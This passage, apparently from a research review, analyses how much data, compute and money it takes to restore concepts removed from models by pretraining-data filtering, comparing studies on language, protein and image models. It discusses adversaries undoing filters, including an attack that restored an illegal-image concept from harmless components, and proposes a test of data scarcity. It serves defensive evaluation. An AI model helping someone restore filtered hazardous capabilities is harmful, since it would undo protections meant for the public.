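Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover the concept. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens, and noted the conflict. Much of the conflict comes from the pretraining totals used to calculate these shares. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in proportion to model size, while Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens.

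In Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering, whether recovery gets easier or harder with model size depends on the measure. Between their smallest and largest models, the number of tokens needed for recovery fell by about a fifth, but the computation rose about sevenfold because a larger model uses more computation per token. As a share of pretraining tokens, the tokens needed for recovery fell from about 0.006% to 0.0005%, because the largest model had trained on nine times as much text.

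Maiwald and colleagues' figures look different. The token counts below follow from the points at which they tested the models.

| Parameters | Computation in exaFLOPs | Tokens | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Up to 131 million | Up to 0.04% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 262–393 million | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
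| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The computation needed for recovery clearly rises with each increase in model size. The number of tokens needed rises up to 650 million parameters, but it may have leveled off after that, since the ranges for the two largest models overlap. From 150 million to 3 billion parameters, it rose by at most a factor of five. If the group had increased the pretraining data twentyfold to match the model size, and recovery had still taken the same number of tokens at each size, recovery tokens would have fallen as a share of pretraining data here too.

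The denominator does not fully explain the difference, because the number of tokens rose in the protein models and fell slightly in the language models. Maiwald and colleagues report that larger models learned more from each step but started further behind their twins, and that the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. The balance could differ for text, or for models trained on less data. Training the same models under both schedules would separate these explanations, but nobody has done so.

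For someone trying to restore a model, the dollar cost matters more than the cost as a share of pretraining. The dollar cost rises with model size in both sets of results, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. If recovery continued to take 1.3 billion tokens, it would cost $10,000 at around 400 billion parameters. That would deter some people, but not a well-funded group. It would also be far less than the cost of training afresh, which restoration would have to match under the strongest removal claim. Even by the highest estimate for the 3-billion-parameter protein model, pretraining used about 240 times as many tokens as recovery.

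### Whether scarce data is the real barrier

If computation costs so little, a filter's protection may depend on how hard the missing data is to find. O'Brien and colleagues make this argument about dangerous biology. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and expect that hazardous data could be harder to obtain than this fairly harmless substitute. Even at only a dollar each to find and check, their 24,453 documents would cost almost 500 times as much as the computation.

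The $200,000 is a poor estimate of an adversary's costs because it paid for test questions as well as documents, and an adversary doesn't need the questions. An adversary might also succeed with fewer or lower-quality documents. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the effort spent on a dataset and the effect of fine-tuning on it is not well understood.

The argument mostly fails for proteins. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding sequences out of their estimate because most of the relevant data is public. They see some promise in controlling access to the data that isn't public, since their models learned little about one viral family from the others. Someone without sequences from the family they wanted could not easily substitute sequences from another.

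The argument is weaker still for the image filter. The unwanted images are illegal and hard to obtain, but Creţu and colleagues' attack needed only the harmless component that the filter had removed, and ordinary pictures of children are easy to find. When an unwanted concept combines several components, the difficulty of restoring it depends on how scarce the filtered component is. A filter that targets a common component is easier to define but also easier to undo.

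Scarce data also protects an open-weight model only until one person finds the data and restores the concept, because that person can then share the restored model for others to download. A developer who relies on this scarcity should therefore estimate how hard restoration would be for the most capable person likely to try, rather than for an average user.

O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they had filtered out, which would have given an adversary a dataset already sorted by subject. Developers can do the same and still measure how much protection comes from the scarcity of such documents. An evaluator could choose a harmless stand-in subject and fine-tune copies of the filtered model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 different documents about it, repeating them so that every copy trains on the same number of tokens. If 100 documents restored the concept almost as well as 10,000, scarcity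 would offer little protection. If recovery stalled without new documents, the developer would have evidence that the missing data is a barrier for that subject, and an estimate of how many documents an adversary would have to find.
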